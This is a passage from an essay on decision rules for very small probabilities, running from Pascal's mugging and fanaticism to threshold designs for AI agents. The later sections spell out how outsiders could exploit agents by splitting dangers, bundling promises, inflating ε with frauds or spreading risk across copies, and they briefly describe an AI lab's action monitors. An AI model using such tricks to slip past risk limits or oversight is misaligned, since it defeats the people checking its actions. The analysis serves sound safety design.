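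Practical considerations may guide that choice. In one example, the chance that a single missile will stop an asteroid is somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million. Rethink Priorities admits that this kind of case casts the most doubt on rounding down. It answers that the agent should act on a higher figure, because wasting the price of a missile is a much smaller mistake than letting everyone die. However, Pascal's mugger can use the same argument, since Pascal loses only one happy day by wrongly trusting him but 1,000 quadrillion happy days by wrongly distrusting him.

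The reply is that remote possibilities often count both for and against an act. If Pascal keeps his wallet, for instance, a second mugger might make him a better offer. When several such possibilities matter and nobody can compare their probabilities, the agent may ignore them all. Her decision then depends on which ones she has thought of. A mugger will mention only his own promise, but an opponent of the missile can give her a reason to round down to zero by mentioning that terrorists might steal it and steer the asteroid towards the Earth.

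The permission to round down may also be too broad. Rethink Priorities notes that a deterministic model of the world gives a great many events a probability of zero. For anyone who takes such a model seriously, the range of probabilities for those events includes zero, so she could always claim that she was allowed to ignore them.

### Ignoring what would need a special explanation

A de minimis risk is one small enough to ignore when making a decision. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) keeps a threshold for such risks but applies it to something other than probability. He claims this overcomes two obstacles that face anyone who defines these risks by probability.

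The first, which he calls the disjunction problem, is the familiar trick of splitting a danger. A disjunction is a claim that one thing or another is true. Suppose 1 house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of it blue and half brown, and both kinds are equally harmful. A homeowner who ignores probabilities below 1 in 15,000 may drill into the wall if she lists the two kinds separately, but not if she lists "asbestos" as a single outcome.

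The other obstacle is the lottery problem. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a tiny chance of killing someone on the way. But they would refuse to get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery that kills that person if they draw the one marked ticket. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely than the drive to kill someone, so a probability threshold that lets people ignore the chance of a fatal crash also lets them ignore the chance of drawing the marked ticket. Smith finds ignoring the marked ticket deeply objectionable, however many tickets there are.

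Smith distinguishes the two cases by how much explanation a death would need. A fatal crash would need a special explanation, such as brake failure, but the marked ticket would not, because it could come up as easily as any other. He ranks possibilities by their degree of abnormality, which is 0 for the most normal and rises with the amount of explanation needed. Under his rule, which we can call the normic rule after his term "normic risk", an agent ignores outcomes whose abnormality is above a threshold, rescales the probabilities of the others, and calculates expected utility as usual.

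The abnormality of a disjunction follows a simple formula:

ab(A or B) = the smaller of ab(A) and ab(B)

Explaining either A or B is enough to explain why "A or B" is true, so the disjunction needs only as much explanation as the easier of the two. If A and B are both abnormal enough to ignore, so is "A or B". It follows that if a danger is too normal to ignore, at least one of its parts is too, however finely someone divides it, so the adviser can't get the agent to ignore the whole danger by splitting it. If he divides it with coin flips, the pieces are all equally normal and the agent counts every one. Barrington's two commanders also get the same verdict, assuming that hitting one building would need no more explanation than hitting another.

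Bundling can still work against an agent who describes outcomes too coarsely. Suppose she ignores anything with a degree above 3, a modest repayment from a stranger has degree 1, and a magical reward has degree 5. "He rewards me somehow" then has degree 1, so she counts it. With the earlier figures for the stranger who wanted her wallet, his offer is worth about a billion units. If she lists the magical reward separately, she ignores it and the offer is worth almost nothing. But Smith proves that once no outcome combines possibilities of different degrees, dividing the outcomes further can't change the verdict. An agent who always divides them that far is therefore safe from this kind of bundling. An ordinary probability threshold has no such stopping point.

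The formula creates a different problem when a danger has many sources. In Smith's example, twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so a failure would need a special explanation. If each support has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is 33 per cent. With 200 supports, it would be 98 per cent. But a collapse is no more abnormal than the failure of a single support, so if the agent may ignore the possibility that one support fails, she may also ignore the possibility of a collapse and move in.

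Smith leaves this problem open. He considers requiring an ignorable outcome to be improbable as well as abnormal, but objects that anyone could divide the collapse into pieces that are each improbable enough. This objection works only if the agent checks each piece separately. She could instead ignore abnormal outcomes only while their total probability stays below a limit, much as tail discounting limits the total probability it cuts off. This limit is again a probability threshold, but splitting outcomes can't get round it. With it, she would count the collapse but could still ignore the crash on the way to the pharmacy.

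Wording can also affect how normal an outcome seems. An adviser who wants a factory owner to take fire seriously can say that one factory in 250 burns every year and that hers is as likely to burn as any other. Another adviser can say that a fire would require a short circuit, a failed alarm and a blocked sprinkler. The first description makes a fire seem like the drawing of a particular lottery ticket, which needs no special explanation. The second makes it seem like a car crash, which does. Smith could reply that a fire needs an explanation whatever its frequency. It is less clear whether asbestos in one house out of 10,000 needs one.

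The normic rule also does not protect against vast prizes in fair lotteries. In the St. Petersburg game, a hundred tails in a row is as normal as any other sequence, so the agent counts every prize. If her utility is unbounded and she trusts the organiser to pay, she will pay any finite sum to play.

Tomi Francis and Kosonen propose that agents should ignore outlandish possibilities. This also separates the mugger's magic from the long run of tails, because a coin landing tails many times isn't outlandish in the way that magic is. Splitting a fire into 401 cases wouldn't make any of them outlandish either. The mugger's best reply is to change his story, for example by replacing the magic with a secret medical technology or promising to use the money to help humanity survive for millions of years. If the test depends on how strange a story sounds, a skilled storyteller can pass it without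 making the promise any more probable. It may also be outlandish to believe any particular strange claim but not to believe the bundled claim that at least one of a million of them is true.

### A ceiling on utility

An agent with bounded utility gives weight to every possibility, but there is a fixed limit to how good or bad it can consider any outcome. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth a million happy days to Pascal. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of it is worth one ten-billionth of a happy day, so he keeps his wallet whatever the mugger promises.

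This approach does best against redescription. The agent maximises expected utility, so splitting and bundling leave her score unchanged as long as her probabilities stay the same. Rewording can change those probabilities, but if it moves a probability of δ from one outcome to another, the score changes by at most δ times the distance between the floor and the ceiling. In the earlier model of partition dependence, Pascal's bias raised his probability of being paid to 1 in 2 trillion. With this ceiling, the promise would still be worth only one two-millionth of a day.

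The drawbacks of a ceiling appear when outcomes are close to it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives a person ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone offers to increase the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if she accepts one more second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already near enough to the ceiling, she should refuse, which seems far too cautious.

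A ceiling can also encourage long shots. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good evidence that past generations lived equally well, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. They can either benefit everyone alive if past generations did live well, or benefit a few people if the conspiracy is real. If past generations did live well, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second option can therefore have higher expected utility, although it will almost certainly help nobody.

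Tarsney identifies a related problem with small changes in probability. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and a mediocre future is worth 0.5. An agent can either add a fixed benefit to whichever future occurs, or shift a 1 in 100,000 probability from the mediocre future to an almost perfect one. The benefit raises the utility of the mediocre future by 0.001 and that of the almost perfect one by practically nothing.

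| Chance of an almost perfect future beforehand | Gain from the sure improvement | Gain from the small shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0000001 | 0.000005 |

When the mediocre future is certain, the agent chooses the sure improvement, which is worth 200 times as much as the small shift. When the almost perfect future is very likely, she chooses the small shift, which is now worth fifty times as much as the improvement. So if a fundraiser wants her to spend money on reducing the risk of human extinction instead of saving a life, he can try to convince her that the risk is already low and that a wonderful future is probably ahead. This would give her new information, not just redescribe the outcomes, but it would reverse her choice between the same two changes.

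Someone could avoid almost all such cases by treating every outcome above some level as equally good. For example, a world with a trillion long, happy lives might already have the highest possible utility. Tarsney finds this implausible, since that person would be indifferent between that world and an even better one, even when both were certain.

### The trilemma behind the devil's trades

The person on the deathbed who traded with the devil shows that some of these costs are unavoidable. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any theory of how good uncertain prospects are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

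- A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of some finite payoff above any sure good. This is fanaticism under another name.
- A timid theory sometimes permits a person to turn down any finite increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a slight fall in its probability.
- A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The argument doesn't assume expected utility theory. Suppose a fall of 0.1 per cent in probability counts as slight. If a theory isn't timid, then for any certain payoff, some larger payoff with probability 0.999 is better. A still larger payoff with probability 0.999² is better again, and so on. After 27,618 steps, the probability is below one in a trillion. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank this last prospect above the original certain payoff. More steps would bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero, so the theory is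 reckless.

A defender can't avoid this problem by accepting only smaller and smaller cuts that bring the probability closer to one half but never below it. Once the probability is close enough to one half, one slight cut reduces it to exactly one half and another takes it lower. A theory that rules out either cut, however large the payoff, is timid.

The next table applies four rules to the original 50,000 trades, each of which multiplies the years of happy life by ten. It assumes that a fair draw decides whether the ticket works and that the person trusts the devil. In the row with a ceiling on utility, every fifty years of life closes half the remaining distance to that ceiling. In the other rows, every year counts equally.

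| Rule | Trades accepted | Chance of living past tonight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without a ceiling | All 50,000 | Less than 1 in 10²¹ | Reckless |
| Normic rule without a ceiling | All 50,000 | Less than 1 in 10²¹ | Reckless |
| Tail discounting with a threshold of 0.001 | 6,904 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Timid |
| Expected utility with a ceiling | 3 | 0.997 | Timid |

Epistemic rounding down would also lead to recklessness here if the agent applies expected utility theory to known chances. Pairwise state discounting is non-transitive and led to circular preferences among three gambles.

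Timidity looks sensible in the last row, where the person stops with a 99.7 per cent chance of living another thousand years. It is harder to defend when the payoff is other people's lives, because the thousandth life saved seems to matter as much as the first. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people. A proposed change would raise the prize to 10,000 people saved, but 1 per cent of the time the machinery would fail and a winning ticket would save only 999. The next change would raise the prize to 100,000, or 998 if the machinery fails. After a thousand changes, the raffle would offer a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and would save nobody if the machinery failed.

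Each change would almost certainly save ten times as many people when the ticket wins, and at worst would save one fewer. A theory that ranks the last raffle no higher than the first must either reject at least one of the changes or violate transitivity.

Tail discounting is timid in an especially abrupt way near its threshold. It ranks a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives no higher than a probability just above it of creating a single good life, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a per cent. An opponent of the larger project therefore needs to reduce its chance of success only slightly. The opponent must change the actual probability, though, because relabelling the outcomes doesn't have the same effect.

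Recklessness has its own problems. For any payoff, a reckless agent can find a second one so large that a one-half chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third so large that a one-quarter chance of it is better than the second, and so on. Beckstead and Thomas combine these payoffs into a version of the St. Petersburg game. If the agent also accepts transitivity and statewise dominance, she must rank the game above every prize it could yield, so she would rather exchange whatever she won for a new ticket.

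She would also become obsessed with infinite rewards. If, for any sure finite life, she prefers a tiny chance of some longer finite life, she should also prefer the same tiny chance of living for ever. A mugger could then exploit her by promising eternal life, without working out how many years to offer, unless she had proof that he was lying.

### Rejecting fanaticism and the role of the background

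Hayden Wilkinson used a similar sequence in 2022 to defend fanaticism. As Rethink Priorities presents it, the sequence starts with saving one life for certain, then moves to saving ten billion with probability 0.999999, then ten billion squared with probability 0.999998. Anyone who rejects fanaticism but keeps transitivity must accept that at some point, perhaps an unknown or vague one, no increase in the payoff is large enough to make up for a slight fall in probability.

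Wilkinson also argued that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas give a version with another galaxy. Suppose n lives exist there with probability p, whatever we do. One option has a very small probability, q, of creating another n lives here, in a case where the distant lives don't exist. The other creates a trillion times as many lives here, with a trillion times the probability, if and only if the distant lives exist.

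Judged by what it achieves here, the second option is far better. But under a timid theory, the ranking may depend on the total number of lives. The first option raises the chance of at least n lives from p to p + q, while the second leaves that chance at p and only adds lives in a case that was already good. For some values of n, p and q, the theory will not rank the second option higher. Someone could therefore change the agent's decision by telling her about a galaxy she will never visit.

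Separability would rule this out, because the distant lives are part of the background to both options. But separability and stochastic dominance together lead to fanaticism, as a longer version of the earlier five-background example shows. Suppose the world already contains some number of lives from 0 to 999,999, with each number equally likely. One option adds one life whatever the number is. The other adds ten million lives if the number is 0, and none otherwise.

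The two options give the same chances of every final number except the highest, which is one million with the first and ten million with the second, so the second is better by stochastic dominance. Under separability, removing the background doesn't change the ranking, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million lives is better than saving one for certain. With a longer list of backgrounds and a bigger prize, the same reasoning works for any probability above zero.

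Jeffrey Sanford Russell showed in 2023 that fanaticism makes it possible to construct gambles, such as Leftie and Rightie, for which the two principles conflict, so a fanatic can't accept both without restriction. Limiting them to prospects with finitely many outcomes removes the contradiction and restores the argument for fanaticism. But the fanatic then needs a reason why principles that seemed obvious should not apply to prospects with infinitely many outcomes.

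These results restrict every rule, but none proves that redescription can defeat every threshold. The trilemma concerns trades that change the actual payoffs and probabilities, and Wilkinson's and Russell's arguments concern how to rank prospects once their descriptions are fixed. Tail discounting is timid, but dividing outcomes more finely doesn't change the scores it assigns. Expected utility theory without a ceiling on utility is reckless, and redescription doesn't affect it either. Cibinel's dilemma between fanatical and circular choices also doesn't show that relabelling an outcome can always reverse the verdict.

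### Moderate positions

Barrett's defence of moderation uses Russell's conflict to show that fanatics have trouble with the same two principles as people who ignore tiny probabilities.

Tarsney proves that avoiding every fanatical verdict leads to circular preferences, assuming only that every outcome could be better and that a better outcome for certain beats a worse one for certain. The thousand trades that left an agent with one day less than she started with follow this proof.

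This doesn't establish fanaticism, because a theory can require neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. To turn his argument into one for even a weak form of fanaticism, Tarsney has to assume that preferences are transitive and complete. Completeness means that the agent always prefers one of two options or regards them as equally good. He considers these assumptions much more contentious, which is part of his case for letting the agent have no preference between a sure good and a long shot.

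Such an agent doesn't have to pay the mugger, but he may still be able to exploit her. Suppose Pascal has ten coins and no preference between the mugger's promise and ten coins, or between the promise and nine coins. His preferences allow him to exchange ten coins for the promise and later exchange the promise for nine coins, which would lose him a coin for certain. He can avoid this by remembering what he gave up and refusing to accept less for the promise, but that requires a rule about sequences of choices, which his preferences between individual options don't supply.

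## Threshold rules in AI agents

The designer of an AI agent has to choose a rule for tiny probabilities in advance, and anyone who learns the rule can try one offer after another against it. A person with no settled view can instead improvise when a mugger returns with a second offer. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan (2026) recommends a probability threshold for AI agents. The paper appeared on the preprint server engrXiv in January 2026, and its page there now links to a published version on IEEE Xplore. It is a short theoretical argument that leaves experiments with simulated agents to future work.

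Razdan discusses agents that, like Pascal, maximise expected utility and have no upper limit on utility. A stranger could get such an agent to hand over money or disclose secrets by promising a large enough reward, and would never have to deliver it.

### Epsilon-screening

Razdan's main remedy is "epsilon-screening", in which the agent's decision module should "automatically discard outcomes with probability below a configured ϵ". The other safeguards are an optional but recommended ceiling on utility and a prior probability that an offer is malicious, which the agent updates with experience.

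Razdan sets a lower and an upper limit on ε. ε should be at least the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception is badly wrong, for instance because of a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception. For a well-designed system, this probability might be 1 in 10 billion or less. The upper limit comes from Nicholas Smith, who requires that ε be no larger than the probability of the most likely outcome, so that the agent never discards every outcome.

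However, Razdan doesn't specify how to divide the possibilities, and applies the threshold sometimes to outcomes, sometimes to whole offers and sometimes to hypotheses. An agent that screens outcomes ignores a stranger's improbable promise of a vast payoff. But if it screens whole offers, adding a modest payment that is likely enough can put the offer above the threshold, so that the agent counts the vast payoff too, as in the earlier cases of bundling.

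An agent that screens outcomes is vulnerable to splitting, which happens easily in software because programs routinely attach random identifiers to their records. Suppose ε is 1 in 10 billion and the agent is considering the earlier option, with a 0.4 chance of a large harm and a 0.6 chance of a small benefit. Suppose also that the system stamps every result with a random 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the agent's list of outcomes includes this number, each harmful outcome has a probability of about 0.9 in 10 billion and each good one about 1.4 in 10 billion. The agent therefore discards all the harmful outcomes and keeps all the good ones. This satisfies Smith's requirement, because the most likely outcome is still above the threshold. With a 40-bit number, the most likely outcome has a probability of about 1 in 2 trillion. Smith's requirement then allows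 ε to be no higher than that, but Razdan's lower limit is 1 in 10 billion, so no threshold satisfies both.

Razdan defends the lower limit by arguing that evidence can never establish a hypothesis that is less likely than a malfunction, because a malfunction would explain the same evidence. This is persuasive when a stranger claims magical powers, since a trick could produce the same display. But it fails for hypotheses that are improbable only because they are specific, since it compares one specific hypothesis with all malfunctions bundled together. Before the agent reads a random 40-bit number, each value has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 trillion, far below a 1 in 10 billion chance of malfunction. After reading it, the agent should still be almost certain of the value. A faulty sensor could have shown any of a trillion numbers, so a malfunction that showed this one was 10 billion times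 less likely than the number itself.

Razdan counts deception as a failure, and it is much more common than 1 in 10 billion. If one message in a thousand tries to deceive the agent, a threshold (ε) based on that rate would be 0.001, and the agent would ignore many real dangers. Razdan suggests adjusting ε where deception is frequent. If the agent raises ε in response, someone who wants it to ignore a danger can first send it a series of obvious frauds. Razdan also allows designers to set ε higher as an extra safety margin, but this protects only against false promises.

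Razdan answers the objection that the agent might ignore a possible nuclear meltdown by arguing that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than cognitive failure, and that specialised safety analyses can use other thresholds. But whether a risk exceeds the threshold depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of melting down in a year, which is 100,000 times the threshold. An agent that controls the reactor minute by minute faces a chance of only about 1 in 53 billion at each decision, which is below the threshold, so it ignores the risk.

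Razdan thinks that a group of independent agents can use a lower threshold, because a majority is unlikely to fail at once. If each of three agents has a 1 in 10 billion chance of failing, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 in 10²⁰. Each agent alone would ignore the 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that Pascal's mugger will pay, but a committee that lowered its threshold to match its reliability would count that chance and hand over the wallet. A low enough ceiling on utility would prevent this, but an agent with such a ceiling hardly needs the threshold to resist the mugger.

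*Anti-Pascaline agent*, an older design from the forum LessWrong, applies ε only once. The agent chooses among policies that each specify what it will do in every situation. It caps each policy's best and worst results, much as Pruss's rule does for a single option, then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Because one calculation covers all the agent's choices, it includes the full combined risk when a small risk recurs 100,000 times.

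A critic on the same forum, in *antipascaline agent*, objects that refusing to give up one unit for an ε chance of some outcome amounts to valuing that outcome at less than 1/ε, which the utility function should already determine. The critic sees no reason for the design except to produce intransitive preferences. But the preferences seem to be transitive, because each policy receives a single score and a ranking by scores can't be circular. The design does violate Independence, as other caps do. No realistic agent can evaluate every policy in the detail the design requires, as the original post acknowledges.

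### Who supplies the list

Razdan describes screening as a step before the main calculation, which suits an explicit planner, a program that works from a list of outcomes and their probabilities. The programmer sets the partition by choosing which variables the program tracks. If a warehouse robot records only whether it hits a person, nobody can split the collision into several outcomes by describing it differently to the robot. But if a language model draws up the list from reports and emails, the people who wrote them influence how many entries a danger gets. Merging equally bad entries before applying the threshold protects against this, as does trimming a ranked list, the method used in tail discounting, but neither adds a danger that nobody mentioned.

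A threshold could also be a trained disposition. Developers might reward a model for dismissing remote possibilities and acting on likelier ones, without writing a number into the program. With no explicit list, the partition of outcomes depends on which descriptions the model has learned to treat alike. Outsiders can influence it through their choice of words, and the developers can find out how much only by testing. For example, a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident each day is about a 1.8 per cent chance over a year. If the model dismisses the daily figure and acts on the yearly one, anyone can change its decision by choosing the unit of time. Developers could train it to respond the same way to both descriptions. Noh and colleagues more than halved a related inconsistency by training on regrouped questions, but much of it remained.

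A separate program could also query a language model for the probability of an outcome and compare the answer with the threshold. Whoever writes the questions sets the partition. If the designer always asks how likely an action is to injure anyone, an outsider can't divide the injury into cases, though text that the model reads may still affect its answer. If the model generates the questions from a user's message, the user can also influence the partition. The program also needs a policy for adding answers, because a model's probabilities for the parts of a danger often don't sum to its probability for the whole.

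A very low threshold is hard to justify from experience in any of these arrangements. If a system has made n independent decisions without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10 billion, the designer needs about 30 billion decisions without a failure.

### One limit for all the hazards

Engineers who plan under uncertainty often use a chance constraint, which limits the probability that a plan fails. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small automated aircraft that carries a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. The passenger accepts a 1 per cent chance of missing the goals of the trip, such as passing through a scenic area, but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering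 a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner rejects every plan that exceeds either limit and chooses the remaining plan with the lowest value on its cost function.

The limit can apply to each hazard separately or to all of them jointly:

Separate: P(hazard i) ≤ t, for every i

Joint: P(hazard 1 or hazard 2 or … or hazard N) ≤ Δ

Separate limits have the same weakness as naive discounting, because an adviser can split a likely disaster into hazards that are each within their limit. Splitting doesn't get around a joint limit, because the chance that at least one of the hazards occurs stays the same. A joint limit also treats 99 deaths and 101 deaths alike if both count as failures, so Barrington's commander Doris is not allowed to fire when the limit is 0.003.

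The joint probability can be very difficult to calculate. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, explain that it requires an integral over many variables, which becomes harder as their number grows. Planners therefore often give each hazard a share of the total, δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and require that

P(hazard i) ≤ δᵢ for every i, and δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ Δ

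This is safe because the chance that at least one hazard occurs is never more than the sum of the hazards' separate chances (Boole's inequality).

Ono and colleagues use the example of a racing driver who accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a wall to show how to choose the shares. Suppose the course has one corner and one straight, and the car's position errors follow a normal distribution. If the driver gives each part a share of 0.0005, the car has to stay 3.29 standard deviations from the wall throughout. If the driver gives the corner 0.0009 and the straight 0.0001, the margins become 3.12 and 3.72. The car can then cut the corner more closely, which saves time, and keep further from the wall on the straight, where the extra distance adds little time.

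Calculating these margins requires knowing how the errors are distributed. If only their average and spread are known, a planner can use the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, but for a share of 0.0005 it needs a margin of almost 45 standard deviations. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg note that this method is far more cautious than necessary when the errors are normally distributed.

Ono and colleagues measured the cost of different methods by planning a path around an obstacle in 100 random positions, with a joint limit of 0.01. The table gives averages, and the results for optimised shares come from the version that plans without feedback.

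| Method | Chance of failure | Control effort | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares | 0.0095 | 0.672 | 25.0 seconds |
| Equal fixed shares | 0.0002 | 0.726 | 0.4 seconds |
| Sampling 100 simulated outcomes | 0.124 | 0.635 | 41.7 seconds |

The sampling method's paths had the lowest objective values only because they failed about twelve times as often as the limit allowed. With so few samples, the simulation can miss a plan's failures by chance, making the plan look safe.

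Ono and colleagues treat the very low failure rate with fixed shares as wasteful, since an ideal solution would use the whole allowance. The optimised shares are better by that standard, but they make failure more than forty times as likely to save about 7 per cent of the effort. The planner chooses them because failure doesn't affect its objective until the limit is reached. A chance constraint thus lets an agent ignore differences in risk below Δ, much as a threshold does. A designer who cares about those differences can also add a penalty for failure to the objective, so that the agent takes a permitted risk only when the benefit is large enough.

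Another drawback of adding up shares is that it overstates the risk when hazards overlap. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) names correlated hazards and badly chosen shares as the two cases in which the method is too cautious. Suppose a fire has a probability of 0.0004, and someone who wants to block a plan lists "a fire", "smoke damage" and "loss of the building", which all occur in exactly the same cases. The sum is 0.0012, so a planner with a limit of 0.001 rejects the plan, although the true chance of failure is only 0.0004. Duplicates can make the agent reject an acceptable plan, but they can't make it accept one that exceeds the limit. Ono and colleagues expect the problem to be small in most practical cases. If the hazards are independent and their shares add up to 1 per cent, the true chance of failure is at least 0.995 per cent.

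### What a joint limit leaves open

A joint limit covers only the failures on its list. If an adviser leaves sabotage off the list, a plan with a 5 per cent chance of sabotage can still satisfy a limit of 0.1 per cent. The designer could add "any other serious harm", but someone then has to estimate its probability, and people tend to underestimate the probability of a catch-all category that is described only briefly.

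The designer also has to choose the period that the allowance covers. If every flight uses its full 1 per cent allowance and the flights are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 flights is about 63 per cent. Continual replanning can hide this accumulated risk. In the method that Marques Barbosa and Löfberg describe, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. If every new plan gets the full allowance, no limit applies to the whole journey. The agent can instead subtract each risk it takes from a fixed total. To make a total of 0.001 last indefinitely, it could use half on the first day, a quarter on the second and so on, but by the twentieth day its allowance would be less than one in a billion, which would make most useful work impossible.

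The limit also gives an agent no guidance when every option exceeds it. Suppose a patient has a 5 per cent chance of dying under the best treatment and a 30 per cent chance without it. A medical agent with a 1 per cent limit on the chance of death has no permitted choice. Its designer might instead limit only the risk that an act adds compared with doing nothing, but whether an act is permitted then depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing, which other people may be able to change.

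A chance constraint applies only to failures, not to vast gains. The agent can't accept a chance of failure greater than Δ, however large the promised gain, which is an advantage over plain expected utility. If disclosing a secret counts as a failure, an agent with a joint limit of 0.001 refuses to disclose it whatever the stranger offers. But Pascal's loss of his wallet probably wouldn't count as a failure. An agent that chooses among the permitted plans by maximising expected utility, with no ceiling on utility, still pays the mugger. To resist him, it needs such a ceiling or a rule that caps or trims the best outcomes.

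### Thousands of copies

Copies of an AI agent can together make far more decisions than one person makes in a lifetime. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published figures on its internal use of agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and the company monitored more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those decisions all came from that platform, each running agent made an average of roughly 1,000 a day.

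Suppose that 30,000 copies of some agent each make 1,000 decisions a day, and that each decision carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a harm that the agent's threshold lets it ignore. The expected number of harms is

30,000 × 1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 3 a day

or about 1,100 a year. If the harms are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is 95 per cent. To keep that daily chance to 1 in 1,000, the designer would have to allow each decision a risk of only about 1 in 30 billion. For the same total over a year, the figure is about 1 in 11 trillion.

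The 30,000 copies need to share one allowance of 0.001 a day, because if each used its own allowance of that size, together they would cause about thirty failures a day. Someone could also divide a dangerous task among the copies so that each copy's share of the risk is small. A central program can prevent this by adding up the risks, if it can identify which ones contribute to the same harm. But when the copies share an allowance, an outsider who persuades one of them to take a risk of 0.0009 leaves the other 29,999 with only 0.0001 between them, which may stop useful work elsewhere.

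Anthropic also monitors agents at more than one level. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system examines records afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. These systems look for misconduct rather than enforce a probability threshold, but a check on individual actions could likewise miss a harm that arises only from many actions together.

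Copies of one agent are unlikely to fail independently, because they share training and flaws. This weakens Razdan's case for giving a group a lower threshold. It also means that a joint limit can miss a serious risk. For example, a hidden flaw might have a 1 in 10 million chance of appearing on any given day and, if it appeared, cause a harm in each of that day's 30 million decisions. The expected number of harms is again three a day, but the chance that any occur is only 1 in 10 million. A joint limit of 0.001 a day on that chance rules out the independent harms but permits the shared flaw. To tell these cases from harmless ones, the agent has to consider the expected amount of harm as well as the probability that any occurs.

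The policy-level caps have a similar gap. When ε is 0.001 and a policy covers all the copies for a day, the agent counts nearly all the independent harms, because it undercounts only on the rare days with more than ten harms, which it treats as having ten. But it ignores the shared flaw completely.

Running many copies of an agent makes it easier to estimate how reliable the agent is. But supporting Razdan's figure of 1 in 10 billion would require 30 billion decisions without a failure, which would take two and a half years at a billion decisions a month. If the agent changed during that time, the earlier decisions might no longer be good evidence about the current version.

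### Which attacks each design stops

The table compares the designs on the assumption that the agent's probabilities are correct. Its joint limit uses the true chance of failure or a safe upper estimate of it.

| Design | Splitting a danger into many outcomes | Adding a likely small prize to a vast promise | Spreading a danger over decisions or copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-screening of outcomes | Fails | Works if the list keeps the prizes apart | Fails |
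| Separate limit on each hazard | Fails | Fails unless the price is a listed failure | Fails |
| Joint limit on failure | Works for listed failures | Fails unless the price is a listed failure | Works if all the decisions share one limit |
| Joint limit with a ceiling on utility | Works for listed failures | Works if the ceiling is low enough | Works if all the decisions share one limit |
| Caps on a whole policy | Works | Works unless a vast outcome is already likely enough | Works if the policy covers every copy |

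The table has no row for trained dispositions because their resistance to exploitation depends on what the model has learned. A model trained to add up related dangers might behave as if it had a joint limit, while one that reacts to each stated probability separately would be as easy to exploit as epsilon-screening.

The joint limit with a ceiling looks like the most practical of these designs, since it doesn't require the agent to compare complete policies. But it still has an abrupt cutoff, so an adviser who can influence the agent's probability estimates can get a plan that is just over the limit accepted. If a plan has a 0.0011 chance of failure and the limit is 0.001, the adviser only has to describe it in a way that lowers the agent's estimate by about a tenth. Including a penalty for failure in the agent's objective reduces what the adviser gains, because the agent still weighs the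 risk after the plan passes the limit.
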